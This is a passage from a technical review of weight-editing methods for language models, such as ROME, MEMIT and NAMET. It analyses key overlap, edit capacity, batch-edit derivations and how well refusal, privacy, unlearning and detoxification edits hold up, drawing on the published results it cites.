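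Within three model families, the distribution of p had higher kurtosis in larger models, which Hu and colleagues interpret as weaker superposition. Kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution, such as how heavy its tails are, so it doesn't by itself show that larger models have less overlap. Doubling every overlap would double the crosstalk but leave the kurtosis unchanged. The sum of squared overlaps is more useful for an editor because it depends on the size of the overlaps.

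### Several edits to one subject

A matrix has only one output for each key, so two edits need different keys to return different values. Editing methods usually take the key at the last token of the subject's name, so "John Smith plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England" produce the same key. If two edits share a key but have different target values, the least-squares solution is about halfway between them. With n such edits, it is close to the average of all n values.

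In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested how much this matters. They built 100 false facts about John Smith and a second set with the same relations and answers but 100 different subjects. With MEMIT, which solves for many edits at once, efficacy on the John Smith facts dropped sharply at a batch size of two and was below 50% at ten. The table gives efficacy for batches of 100.

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
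|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

When MEMIT edited one subject, specificity was 98% to 100%, which Dong and colleagues attribute to failed edits that changed little. Efficacy did not drop this way when fine-tuning was used on a shared subject. The researchers also tested batches whose keys were close together but not identical, and found that efficacy was lower when the average distance between keys was smaller.

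MEMIT-Merge searches for a single value that makes the model give every new answer about the subject. This can work because the rest of the prompt specifies which attribute to produce. The paper reports efficacy above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT's was around 50%, but the table shows that one value could not reliably encode 100 attributes.

A merged value is also fragile. Liu, Si and colleagues added random noise to edited values and measured how much each could tolerate before the model's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 90%. The average limit was 92.9 for separate facts and 23.3 for merged ones. The difference of 26.1 between phrasings is well below the first limit but above the second, so a merged edit may work on the original statement and fail on a question about it.

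Privacy edits keyed to a person's name conflict when they need different outputs. Replacing the person's telephone number, address and employer with three different placeholders requires three values for one key. If the model gives the same refusal to all three requests, one value is enough.

### Collisions in large batches

Edits with different subjects can also interfere once there are enough of them. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *NAMET*, used MEMIT to write 200, 500 and 1,000 facts into Llama-2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. They counted an edit as successful only if the model produced the new answer. They also calculated a key collision score for each edit, the average squared cosine between its key and those of the other edits, and added the scores together.

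| Edits | Llama-2 7B, efficacy | Llama-2 7B, total key score | DeepSeek 7B, efficacy | DeepSeek 7B, total key score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98.5% | 0.19 | 99.5% | 0.21 |
| 500 | 90.0% | 0.41 | 98.6% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 86.8% | 0.72 | 97.8% | 1.03 |

The total is the sum of an edit's squared cosines with all the others, averaged over the edits. A key's overlap with itself would add 1, so figures below 1 must exclude it. On that reading, 0.19 for 200 edits corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.031, and 0.72 for 1,000 edits corresponds to 0.027. The total rose because each edit had small overlaps with more keys, not because the keys were more similar in the larger batch. A typical cosine of 0.03 is close to the average of 0.04 found by Liu, Si and colleagues, but about three times what random keys would give.

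Within each model, efficacy fell as the total score rose, but DeepSeek 7B had higher totals and better results, so the score can't be used to compare models. It also misses some failures. At 1,000 edits in Llama-2 7B, 73% of the failed edits had key scores in the top half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Dai and colleagues also report that over 90% of failures ranked in the top half on at least one of three collision scores, but 87.5% would do so by chance if the scores were independent.

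The scores were more informative when other text preceded the prompt. With 200 edits in Llama-2 7B, a prefix of 50 tokens reduced efficacy from 98.5% to 77.4%. Efficacy was 28% for the ten edits with the highest key scores and 54% for the ten with the lowest. An editor could use the scores to choose which edits to test under varied wording.

Overlapping subject matter causes similar trouble. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, used MEMIT to edit facts in French and Chinese in Llama-3 8B. Efficacy was 86% for varied facts. For 100 facts of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", it was 71% in French, 64% in Chinese and 56% in an even mixture of the two. They did not report key cosines for these groups, so the shared template may have interfered in other ways as well. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) argues that such crowding is inherent in learned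 representations because training places similar concepts close together, which lets a model generalize between them. Safety edits on one topic are likely to be harder to store than the same number of unrelated facts.

The keys come from the model, so Dai and colleagues separate the values instead. Their method, NAMET, places meaningless padding tokens before the prompts while it searches for each value, which makes the values less alike. It kept efficacy above 90% for 10,000 facts in all six models tested. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) gives a reason this can help. The overlap between two rank-one changes is proportional to the overlap of their keys times the overlap of their corrections, so orthogonal corrections make the changes orthogonal even if the keys are not. Some crosstalk remains, because the second edit still moves the first edit's output, but it does so at right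 angles to the first correction and therefore doesn't directly undo it.

### Predicting capacity from geometry

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, turned squared overlaps into a prediction of recall. Their memory adds up outer products, as in a plain sum, after converting each key into R random features. If the values are random, the cosine between the output for key i and the correct value is approximately

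1 / √(1 + (N − 1)/R + Sᵢ)

where N is the number of stored pairs and Sᵢ is the sum of the squared similarities between key i and all the other keys. More features reduce the middle term, but Sᵢ remains however large R becomes. When Sᵢ is negligible, a recall cosine of 0.95 takes about 9.3 features per stored pair.

For raw cosines, the average Sᵢ is Dai and colleagues' total key score. With unlimited features, a plain sum would have a recall cosine of about 0.92 for the 200 edits in Llama-2 7B and 0.76 for the 1,000 edits. MEMIT solves for the edits jointly and recalls them better than a plain sum, so these figures measure the difficulty of the keys, not MEMIT's performance.

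Zhang and colleagues also found that effective rank, the number of directions that carry most of the variation in a spectrum, doesn't determine retrieval alone. Two sets of keys with similar effective ranks can need very different amounts of memory.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 keys are orthogonal to everything else, and the other ten are identical to one another. Each of the ten has an Sᵢ of 9 and a predicted recall cosine of 0.32, while the other 990 have perfect recall. The average Sᵢ is 0.09. If every key had that Sᵢ, each would have a recall cosine of 0.96. With keys of length 1, the spectrum fixes the average Sᵢ, so it can't distinguish these cases, and an editor needs Sᵢ for each edit.

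Zhang and colleagues tested their formula on artificial keys, photographs and medical scans, with exact keys as queries. Other researchers have studied feed-forward blocks directly. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, constructed gated blocks that store facts and calculated their margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and its strongest competitor. For F facts with evenly spread keys and values, d entries per key and m hidden units, the margin is at least

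1 − constant × √(F log F / (md))

The 1 in the formula is the signal, and the rest is crosstalk. For uneven geometry, the formula multiplies the crosstalk by three penalties, for crowded keys, crowded values and harmful alignment between the two, and also adjusts the signal. The key penalty depends on the largest sum of squared overlaps for any fact, so a single crowded key can lower the guarantee for the whole block. Because F, the number of facts, appears under a square root, doubling the combined penalty cuts F to roughly a quarter at the same level of crosstalk.

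These bounds explained at least 95% of the variation in measured margins. Garcia and colleagues also found that a transformer needs a margin well above zero to use a block reliably, because attention supplies slightly noisy keys.

The largest cosine in a set is a poor substitute for such measures. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of predicting how many parameters a block needs from the geometry of its values. The largest cosine between two values explained about 44% of the variation for blocks built by formula and 10% for trained blocks. The paper's own measure, decodability, explained over 97% for both. Decodability is how clearly the best possible output could distinguish each value from its nearest competitor. Like the margin bounds, this result applies to blocks that store a chosen set of facts from the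 start, so neither gives the number of edits that fit into a trained layer.

### Testing a budget of 13 edits

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, does give such a number. The maximum number of edits before the damage to other facts becomes unacceptable is

K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

In this formula, τ is the largest acceptable change in another fact's output, η is the average size of a correction, α is the number of stored features divided by d, and c/√d is the typical overlap between two keys. For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, τ = 0.1, c = 1.10, η = 0.87 and α = 2.1. These values give a result of 12.8, and Guo recommends retraining the model instead of making further edits.

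The formula follows if each edit changes an average bystander by cη(1 − 1/α)/√d, about 0.0078, and K edits change it by K times as much. That assumes the changes all point the same way. If they are independent, some cancel, and their typical total grows with √K. Guo's own proof has the variance of the total growing in proportion to K, which means √K growth in its size, but then states the linear budget anyway. Including the size of the corrections, the variance is Kη²c²(1 − 1/α)/d. Setting this equal to τ² gives

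K = τ²d / (c²η²(1 − 1/α))

The budget is now proportional to d instead of √d, and the same constants give about 85 edits.

In practice, interference can grow either linearly with K or as √K. Hu and colleagues describe it as accumulating linearly, yet they find that p is centered on zero, which would lead to √K growth if the overlaps were independent. By contrast, *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) reports that in models that process both images and text, later updates in a long sequence increasingly changed the same weights in the same direction, so their effects accumulated instead of cancelling. An editor can check for this by calculating whether the cosines and corrections of the planned edits tend to share a sign.

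The choice of d = 4,096 is also doubtful. That is the width of the hidden state in Llama-2 7B, but the keys entering the matrix that ROME edits have 11,008 entries. With α = 2.1, Guo assumes about 8,600 features. If d were 11,008, the same number of features would give an α below 1, and the formula would set no limit.

Guo's experiments still show damage after few edits. The table gives retention, the share of 5,000 trivia facts that Llama-2 7B still knew.

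| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

With ROME, retention fell below 90% between 10 and 15 edits, close to the predicted 13. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Guo chose τ to match the point where retention measurably declines, and values of τ from 0.05 to 0.15 give budgets from 6 to 19. The comparison across models is more persuasive, because the observed limits of 5, 6, 9 and 13 edits for hidden widths from 768 to 4,096 rise roughly with √d, much more slowly than d. The revised figure of 85 is therefore no safer as a budget, but it shows how strongly the answer depends on an assumption that the proof doesn't justify.

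The results for MEMIT fit less well. Guo predicts a budget of 38 edits spread over three layers and writes that retention stayed above 90% until about 25 edits. But in the thesis's table, retention was 83.7% at 25 edits and must have fallen below 90% soon after 15.

Other researchers report far larger numbers of edits. Yu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B with MEMIT and measured an efficacy of 94.6% and a specificity of 88.3% on CounterFact. ROME's efficacy after the same number of edits was 9.6%. NAMET's 10,000 facts are almost 800 times Guo's budget of 13 edits for one layer. Guo's rule for several layers would raise that budget only to 64 edits, even with five layers.

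Part of the difference is that the researchers measured different things. Guo tested whether the model still knew thousands of unrelated facts, while efficacy covers only the edits and CounterFact's specificity covers only related subjects. The researchers also made the edits differently. Guo derived the budget for sequential edits by adding up the damage from separate rank-one writes, whereas a batch method can compensate for overlaps among the edits' keys. Thirteen edits is therefore a reasonable point to start checking for damage when making edits one at a time with ROME, but it is not the layer's capacity.

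## Turning a list of safety requirements into a count of edits

A factual edit usually needs one key, because it has one subject and one answer, but a safety requirement can need many. A rule against explaining how to build a bomb has to hold when the request comes in Hindi, inside a story or halfway through a long conversation, and each version can reach the edited matrix as a different key. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how much of a layer they will fill. A more useful measure is the number of independent directions their keys span.

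### How far one write reaches

How well a plain write carries over to a rephrased prompt depends on the cosine between the keys of the original and rephrased prompts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compares these subject keys for 500 edits. The average cosine fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. ROME's success on the original prompts stayed high in the later layers, but its generalization fell. At a cosine of 0.50, a quarter of the rephrased key's squared length lies along the edited key, and a plain write does not act on the rest.

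Phrasings that an edit misses entirely can cause a large share of its failures. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores new facts in a lookup table of short word sequences instead of a feed-forward matrix, so researchers can see which entries a prompt activates. After 2,000 edits, 78 of 4,000 held-out paraphrases activated no entry for their own fact, and these 78 accounted for half of all failures. The other paraphrases succeeded 97% to 99% of the time.

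An edit also may not affect a prompt written in a different language. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, edited six models on harmful requests in English and tested them in eight other languages. For most models, the protection largely failed to carry over. The main exception was Qwen2-7B edited with DINM, a method that finds the layer where safe and unsafe text differ most and changes it by gradient descent. The study did not measure keys, but its results suggest that a rule's key set should include every language where the rule must hold.

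### Counting directions instead of rules

To count directions, an editor can run the model on many versions of every rule, collect the keys as the columns of a matrix K, and find the fewest directions that hold, say, 95% of the keys' total squared length. The exact rank of K would be too high, because small accidental differences make almost every key linearly independent of the others. For methods that use the key covariance C, the editor should first whiten the keys in the same way as in the edit.

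A rare phrasing can lie almost entirely outside the counted directions without the total showing it. The editor should therefore leave some phrasings of each rule out of the count, then check how much of each omitted phrasing's squared length lies within the counted directions.

Suppose, for illustration, that a list has 200 rules with 30 phrasings each, which gives 6,000 keys, and that each key has 4,096 entries.

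| Assumption about the keys | Independent directions |
|---|---|
| Every phrasing adds a direction | 6,000, more than the layer has |
| Five directions per rule, none shared | 1,000 |
| Five per rule, two of them common to all rules | 602 |
| Five per rule, three of them common to the ten rules on a topic | 460 |
| Nine languages, with five new directions per rule in each | 9,000, more than the layer has |
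| Nine languages, each shifting all English keys by one fixed vector | 1,008 |

The same list could fill about a tenth of the layer or need more room than it has. In a layer with 3,000 independent preserved keys, a set with 1,000 directions would take up nearly all the remaining room and need large weight changes, while one with 460 would fit more easily. The assumption about languages matters most, and an editor can test it by translating a few dozen prompts and comparing their keys with those of the originals.

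Shared directions save room, but they also make outputs depend on one another. If two phrasings both produce the same refusal, a third whose key is the average of theirs will produce it too, but one whose key is their difference will produce zero because the two refusals cancel. Rules that share directions can likewise conflict if they need different answers. A shared direction may also represent something harmless, such as the form of a request for instructions, in which case an edit along it would affect requests for recipes as well as requests for bomb-making instructions.

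### One target or many

Many safety edits can share a target, such as a refusal or a neutral placeholder. Let V* be the matrix of target values, with one column per key. If every column is the same vector, V* has rank 1 however many rules there are. But the edit must also cancel the current outputs WK, which usually differ from key to key, so the change it has to supply, V* − WK, usually has a higher rank.

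Sharing the correction instead of the target removes this complication. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, use this approach to make a model decline questions about chosen facts. They take a matrix's average output on prompts that the model already declines to answer, and subtract its average output on the prompts to forget. They then train the matrix to add this difference, r, to its output at every token of the prompts to forget. An exact solution would have the form

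Δ = r fᵀ, with f·k = 1 for each key to redirect and f·k = 0 for each preserved key

This Δ has rank 1, but f has to satisfy a separate equation for every independent key. A shared correction therefore reduces the number of output directions to one but doesn't change the number of key directions. Shen and colleagues also derived a closed-form solution, but they used gradient descent in practice because it took less computation.

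Neither kind of sharing protects harmless prompts. Under a shared correction, the output for any other key k moves by (f·k)r, so a harmless prompt whose key is near the edited keys moves toward refusal. Sharing a correction can increase the damage. Suppose 200 edited keys are orthogonal, all keys and corrections have length 1, and a harmless prompt's key has a cosine of 0.01 with each edited key. The harmless output moves by 0.01 × √200, or 0.14, if the corrections are orthogonal to one another, but by 0.01 × 200, or 2, if they are all the same vector. The second shift is twice the intended correction for a harmful prompt.

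The evidence is mixed on whether harmful and harmless prompts are far enough apart to avoid this. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the strongest directions in a model's activations on useful and harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts per dataset. It finds that these directions overlap more than chance would predict, and it finds no separate subspace for harmful prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports a linear map that pushes harmful prompts toward refusal and leaves the activations of harmless ones largely unchanged. It adds the correction while the model runs, without editing weights, and restricts the map to directions that harmless prompts hardly use. The two findings are compatible if harmful prompts share their strongest directions with harmless ones but differ in weaker directions. An edit would then have to use those weaker directions, where the same correction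 takes a larger weight change.

Giving each kind of rule its own form of refusal may not help. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but pushing a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The direction mainly affects the style of the refusal.

Separate targets can still improve the answers. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared stock "I don't know" replies with refusals the model wrote for each question. The tailored refusals held up better when the questions were rephrased, and human judges found them more relevant. Tailored refusals also raise the rank of V*, so an editor has to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra output directions.

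### Private data and forgotten facts

Ruzzetti and colleagues made the largest set of safety edits in a language model, covering 866 private items in GPT-J, as counted with 200-token prompts. Each type of item had a standard placeholder, so hundreds of keys shared a few answers. Prompts that gave only a person's name in a short template recovered 114 items before the edits and none afterward.

The side effects were small. Accuracy on three reasoning tests did not change, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.96 to 6.48 on one version of the LAMBADA test.

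The choice of key affected how well the edits carried over to other prompts. When Ruzzetti and colleagues edited only the web addresses with MEMIT, they tied each edit to the nearest person's name in the text. Leaks fell from 168 to 16 with the full 200-token prompts, but only from 112 to 39 with the last 50 tokens. Their own method, which takes the key from the last token of the prompt, left two leaks in each case. It also spreads the change over more layers than MEMIT does, so the better key may explain only part of the difference.

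The largest unlearning test uses ordinary facts in place of sensitive ones. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.2 3B forget 1,000 facts from CounterFact by mapping them all to the end-of-text token. They compared MEMIT with AlphaEdit and with a gradient-based version of their own method. AlphaEdit adds null-space projection, which restricts the edit to key directions that the preserved keys use little.

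| Method | Probability of old answer, edited prompts | Probability of old answer, rephrased prompts | Accuracy on neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| MEMIT | 13.8% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| ZeroUnlearn, gradient version | 0.0% | 5.1% | 12.4% |

AlphaEdit almost eliminated the old answers on the edited prompts, but rephrasing the prompts restored about half of the answers' original probability. The method that suppressed old answers most also damaged neighboring facts most, as expected if a shared target spreads to nearby keys. Perplexity hardly changed, so a general language test would have missed this damage. On ZsRE, even the strongest of these methods only reduced the old answer's probability from 33.8% to 25.3%.

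Lin and colleagues also tested a closed-form version on 50 facts at a time. It multiplies W from the left by a matrix that removes the directions of the old outputs, and it does so for every input. They argue that n items leave at least d − n output directions free, where d is the width of the hidden state. In Llama-3.2 3B, where d is 3,072, 50 items would remove at most 1.6% of the directions, but 1,000 could remove a third. For the larger set, they instead added a change to W that keeps the outputs for the preserved keys the same.

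Refusal edits can also break a model at counts it would easily handle for factual edits. Li and colleagues mapped 40 facts to refusals in Llama2-7B and scored the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, which was 0.82 before the edits.

| Method | Facts to forget | The same facts, rephrased | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

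ROME and MEMIT made the model forget everything, although MEMIT can store thousands of new facts in other models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the length of the editing sequence. The edits' shared target, refusal, may also have contributed, because corrections toward it add up instead of cancelling. AlphaEdit did much better here. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented contracts and then removed 20 facts about them, the overlap on the remaining contract facts fell from 1.0 to 0.25.

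Li and colleagues then reduced the number of edits by joining several questions into one prompt with a single refusal as its target. This is possible only because the questions can share an answer. Merging 80 facts to be forgotten into groups of five left 16 edits. With merging, ROME and MEMIT scored 1.62 and 1.63 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, where 2 is ideal and a broken model scores about 1. AlphaEdit scored 1.64 without merging. Larger groups worked less well because the longer prompts were harder to store.

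Shen and colleagues report the best resistance to rephrasing, but they worked with small sets, such as the facts about one invented author. In three models fine-tuned on invented contracts, overlap with the forgotten answers stayed below 0.04 on paraphrased questions. But storing Llama2-7B's weights at lower precision raised its overlap from 0.007 to 0.167, so some of the old knowledge could be recovered without rewording the questions. *REVS* (2024), another method for removing memorized personal data, lists scaling to more targets as an open problem.

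### Harmful behavior

Early results suggested that rules about behavior might need very few edits. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024), which introduced DINM, reports that an edit based on one unsafe example can protect against several categories of harm. Dong and colleagues later found that some of this apparent protection came from broken output. After strong DINM edits, Llama3-8B and two Mistral models answered almost entirely in repeated words, which safety classifiers label as harmless.

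Dong and colleagues also tested whether such edits accumulate. They applied ten unsafe examples one after another and, after each edit, counted unsafe or repetitive answers to all ten. The count fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became repetitive, and in Ministral-8B the edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased. Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. Even ten behavioral edits can therefore interfere, but the researchers used one random order of edits and a gradient-based method, so these numbers are not limits for closed-form editing.

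Closed-form detoxification usually avoids separate rules. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, ProFS. It compares a model's activations on toxic and non-toxic text to find a few toxic directions, the columns of V, and then replaces W with (I − VVᵀ)W. This removes those directions from the output for every input, so the edit needs no keys and uses no room in the space of keys. However, it also changes harmless outputs that contain the same directions.

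*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) improved on ProFS by finding one set of toxic directions for all layers. Removing these directions from Qwen3-8B lowered the average toxicity score on prompts that invite toxic text from 0.45 to 0.25 and raised perplexity from 10.6 to 11.4. Removing the same number of random directions left toxicity at 0.46 and raised perplexity to 13.8, so the choice of directions mattered. In a smaller Qwen3 model, switching off the 500 hidden units most associated with toxicity lowered the score by only 0.04. Duan and colleagues conclude that the remaining units can combine to produce the same content. Such a subspace edit can make a model less toxic overall, but it can't enforce 200 separate rules.

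*BiasEdit* (2025) reports edits for gender, racial and religious bias with only small losses on general tasks. It uses trained editor networks instead of a formula, so it too gives no count for closed-form edits. The word-based jailbreak defenses use a formula, but their lists contain only a few dozen words.

There is therefore little evidence that large numbers of safety edits work. The sets of 2,000 to 10,000 edits in language models consist of facts, and the 866 privacy edits share a few placeholders and extend over all layers. No study published by December 2026 appears to have combined hundreds of distinct behavioral rules in one language model by closed-form editing, and the largest test of distinct unsafe behaviors covers ten. Someone with 200 rules can calculate whether the rules' keys fit into a layer, but has to test whether the refusals hold.

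## Writing all the edits at once

An editor who solves for all the edits together can account for every overlap among them and limit the change to the layer's other outputs. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced MEMIT, a method that put 10,000 facts into GPT-J this way.

### Deriving the write

Let K₁ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of the n edits, V₁ the matrix of their target values, and K₀ the matrix of preserved keys. The editor wants a change Δ that gives a small error on the new pairs and also a small change in the preserved outputs. The editor therefore minimizes

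‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets how much preservation counts. The solution takes three steps:

1. Let R = V₁ − WK₁. Each column of R is the correction that one edit needs, and the quantity to minimize becomes ‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖².
2. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero, so (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0.
3. Collecting the terms that contain Δ gives Δ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ.

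Multiplying by the inverse of the matrix in brackets gives the batch write:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The factors after R turn an input k into n weights, one for each edit, and multiplying by R adds up the corrections using those weights. In a plain sum of writes, the weights would depend only on the dot products between k and the edited keys. The inverse makes the weights smaller for inputs in directions that the preserved keys use heavily, and compensates for overlaps among the edited keys.

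Nobody knows exactly which keys a model stored in training, so MEMIT estimates the key covariance C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and uses λC in place of λK₀K₀ᵀ. On this scale, which we use from here on, λ acts like a number of preserved keys. MEMIT sets λ = 15,000 for GPT-J, which gives the old contents as much weight as 15,000 typical keys.

### Exact recall as a special case

An editor can also demand that every new pair be exact and minimize only the change in the preserved outputs. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, solved this version for a whole batch and called the method EMMET:

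Δ = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹

With a single edit, R is the vector δ and K₁ is the vector k, so the formula becomes ROME's write, δkᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Replacing C with the identity matrix gives the plain write, δkᵀ / |k|².

MEMIT's formula can be rearranged into almost the same form:

Δ = R(λI + K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹

The only difference is the term λI, where I is the identity matrix, so MEMIT approaches exact recall as λ approaches zero. Exact recall of arbitrary values requires linearly independent keys. Gupta and colleagues found that the matrix K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁ was often nearly non-invertible, which caused large rounding errors, so they added 0.1I to it.

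That addition turns EMMET back into MEMIT with a tenth of the weight on C, which probably explains much of what Gupta and colleagues observed. The two methods reached the same peak performance and damaged general language tasks to a similar degree, but EMMET needed a larger preservation weight to reach that peak. Gupta and colleagues offer another reason why exactness doesn't help. Each key is an average over several contexts, so it only approximates the key that a real prompt produces.

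### What overlapping keys cost

The earlier example had a matrix with one row and the keys A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the editor wants to raise the output for B by 1 without changing the output for A. A plain write for B is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and also raises A's output by 0.6. To leave A's output unchanged, the write's first entry must be zero, so its second entry must be 1/0.8 = 1.25. This joint solution, (0, 1.25), removes the crosstalk but is 25% longer than the plain write. For two keys of length 1 with cosine c, the joint solution has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is about 7.1 when c is 0.99.

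The length matters because a write also changes the layer's output for other keys. On average, a write of length 7.1 moves the output for a key in a random direction 7.1 times as far as a write of length 1. A batch can therefore return every requested value without error and still damage the outputs for other keys much more than the same number of edits with orthogonal keys would.

The size of the joint edit also depends on the targets. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* proves in general that close keys with distant targets require a larger matrix. For two keys, the matrix must stretch the distance between the keys to the distance between their targets. A and B are 0.894 apart, so targets of 1 and −1 require a stretch of at least 2.24, which is exactly the length of the joint solution found earlier, (1, −2). At a cosine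 of 0.99, the minimum stretch would be 14.1. If both targets were 1, the solution would be (1, 0.5), with a length of 1.12, compared with 1.41 for two orthogonal keys. Overlap therefore reduces the size of the edit needed to send related prompts to one refusal, but increases the size needed to separate a harmful prompt from a harmless one.

A positive λ limits the write's length but leaves some error. The table shows the best write for the case where the preserved keys spread evenly over both directions, which makes the penalty λ times the write's squared length.

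| Cosine of A and B | λ | Change for B (target 1) | Change for A (target 0) | Length of write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 | near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

When two keys have a cosine of 0.6, the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. At 0.99, the write hardly separates the keys and moves both outputs about halfway. MEMIT similarly averages conflicting values when Dong and colleagues edit one subject repeatedly.

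### Finding the targets and spreading the change

MEMIT computes its targets before it changes any weights. For each edit, it searches for a vector to add to the hidden state at the subject's last token, just after the last layer to be edited, so that the model gives the new answer. On GPT-J, each search takes 25 steps of gradient descent over prompts that begin with random text, and MEMIT caps the vector's length at three quarters of the hidden state's. It computes each target independently of the others. For 10,000 edits, the searches took about 6.5 hours and updating the weights took 0.9 hours. Meng and colleagues point out that the searches could run in parallel.

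MEMIT then spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less damage. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order:

1. It runs the model and measures how far the hidden state after layer 8 is from each target.
2. It collects the keys at layer 3 and uses the batch formula to write one sixth of the remaining difference.
3. It runs the changed model again, because new outputs from layer 3 alter the keys and hidden states in later layers.
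4. It writes one fifth of the remaining difference at layer 4, one quarter at layer 5, and so on, until layer 8 receives all that is left.

Every layer receives the keys of all the edits, so spreading the corrections across layers makes them smaller in each matrix but doesn't reduce the number of pairs each matrix has to hold.

In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that these equal shares are inaccurate. The hidden state needed after layer 8 may be a poor guide to what layer 3 should add. In three models, they added the assigned share to one layer's output at a time. Only the last layer's share made the new answer nearly certain, while the first layer's raised that answer's probability by less than 0.1. This difference is partly by design, since the early layers are supposed to supply only a fraction of the change.

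In a more informative test, they calculated a new target at each layer after writing the layer before it. In Llama 3 8B, the search for a target took an average of 25 steps at layer 4, 11 at layer 5, fewer than one at layer 6 and none after that. Writing to the first two layers had already made nearly all the edits. Their method, BLUE, therefore writes only to the first and last layers of MEMIT's range and calculates a target for each.

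### The 10,000-fact experiment

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on CounterFact with 17 batch sizes from 1 to 10,000, after removing edits that gave different answers to the same question. ROME, applied one edit at a time, worked well for up to 10 edits but had begun to deteriorate by 32. MEMIT did best with large numbers of edits. The table shows its results on GPT-J for 1 edit and for 10,000. The single-edit row comes from Gupta and colleagues, who averaged the results of about 1,000 separate edits spread over the same layers.

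| Model and method | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 10,000 | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 0 | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 10,000 | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

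Between one edit and 10,000, MEMIT's efficacy barely fell, while its generalization and specificity each dropped by more than eight points. All three scores use CounterFact's looser rule for success. Under ZsRE's stricter rule, MEMIT's efficacy was still 96.7% for 10,000 facts. Fine-tuning had the highest efficacy on CounterFact, but the fine-tuned model's text became so repetitive that Meng and colleagues describe a complete failure of generation.

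They also tested whether similar edits interfere with one another more than varied ones. In batches of up to 700 edits, they mixed two kinds of fact, such as people's citizenship and countries' official languages. The mixtures scored close to the average of the two kinds edited alone. They should have scored higher if facts of the same kind interfered strongly with one another. This is evidence against strong interference within a topic, at least in GPT-J at these batch sizes, although Yu and colleagues later found lower efficacy for a set of facts about capitals in Llama 3 8B.

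Some small batches were harder than these figures suggest. When Meng and colleagues wrote 289 facts about which of 18 constellations a star belongs to, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 53% to 86%.

### Batches in newer models

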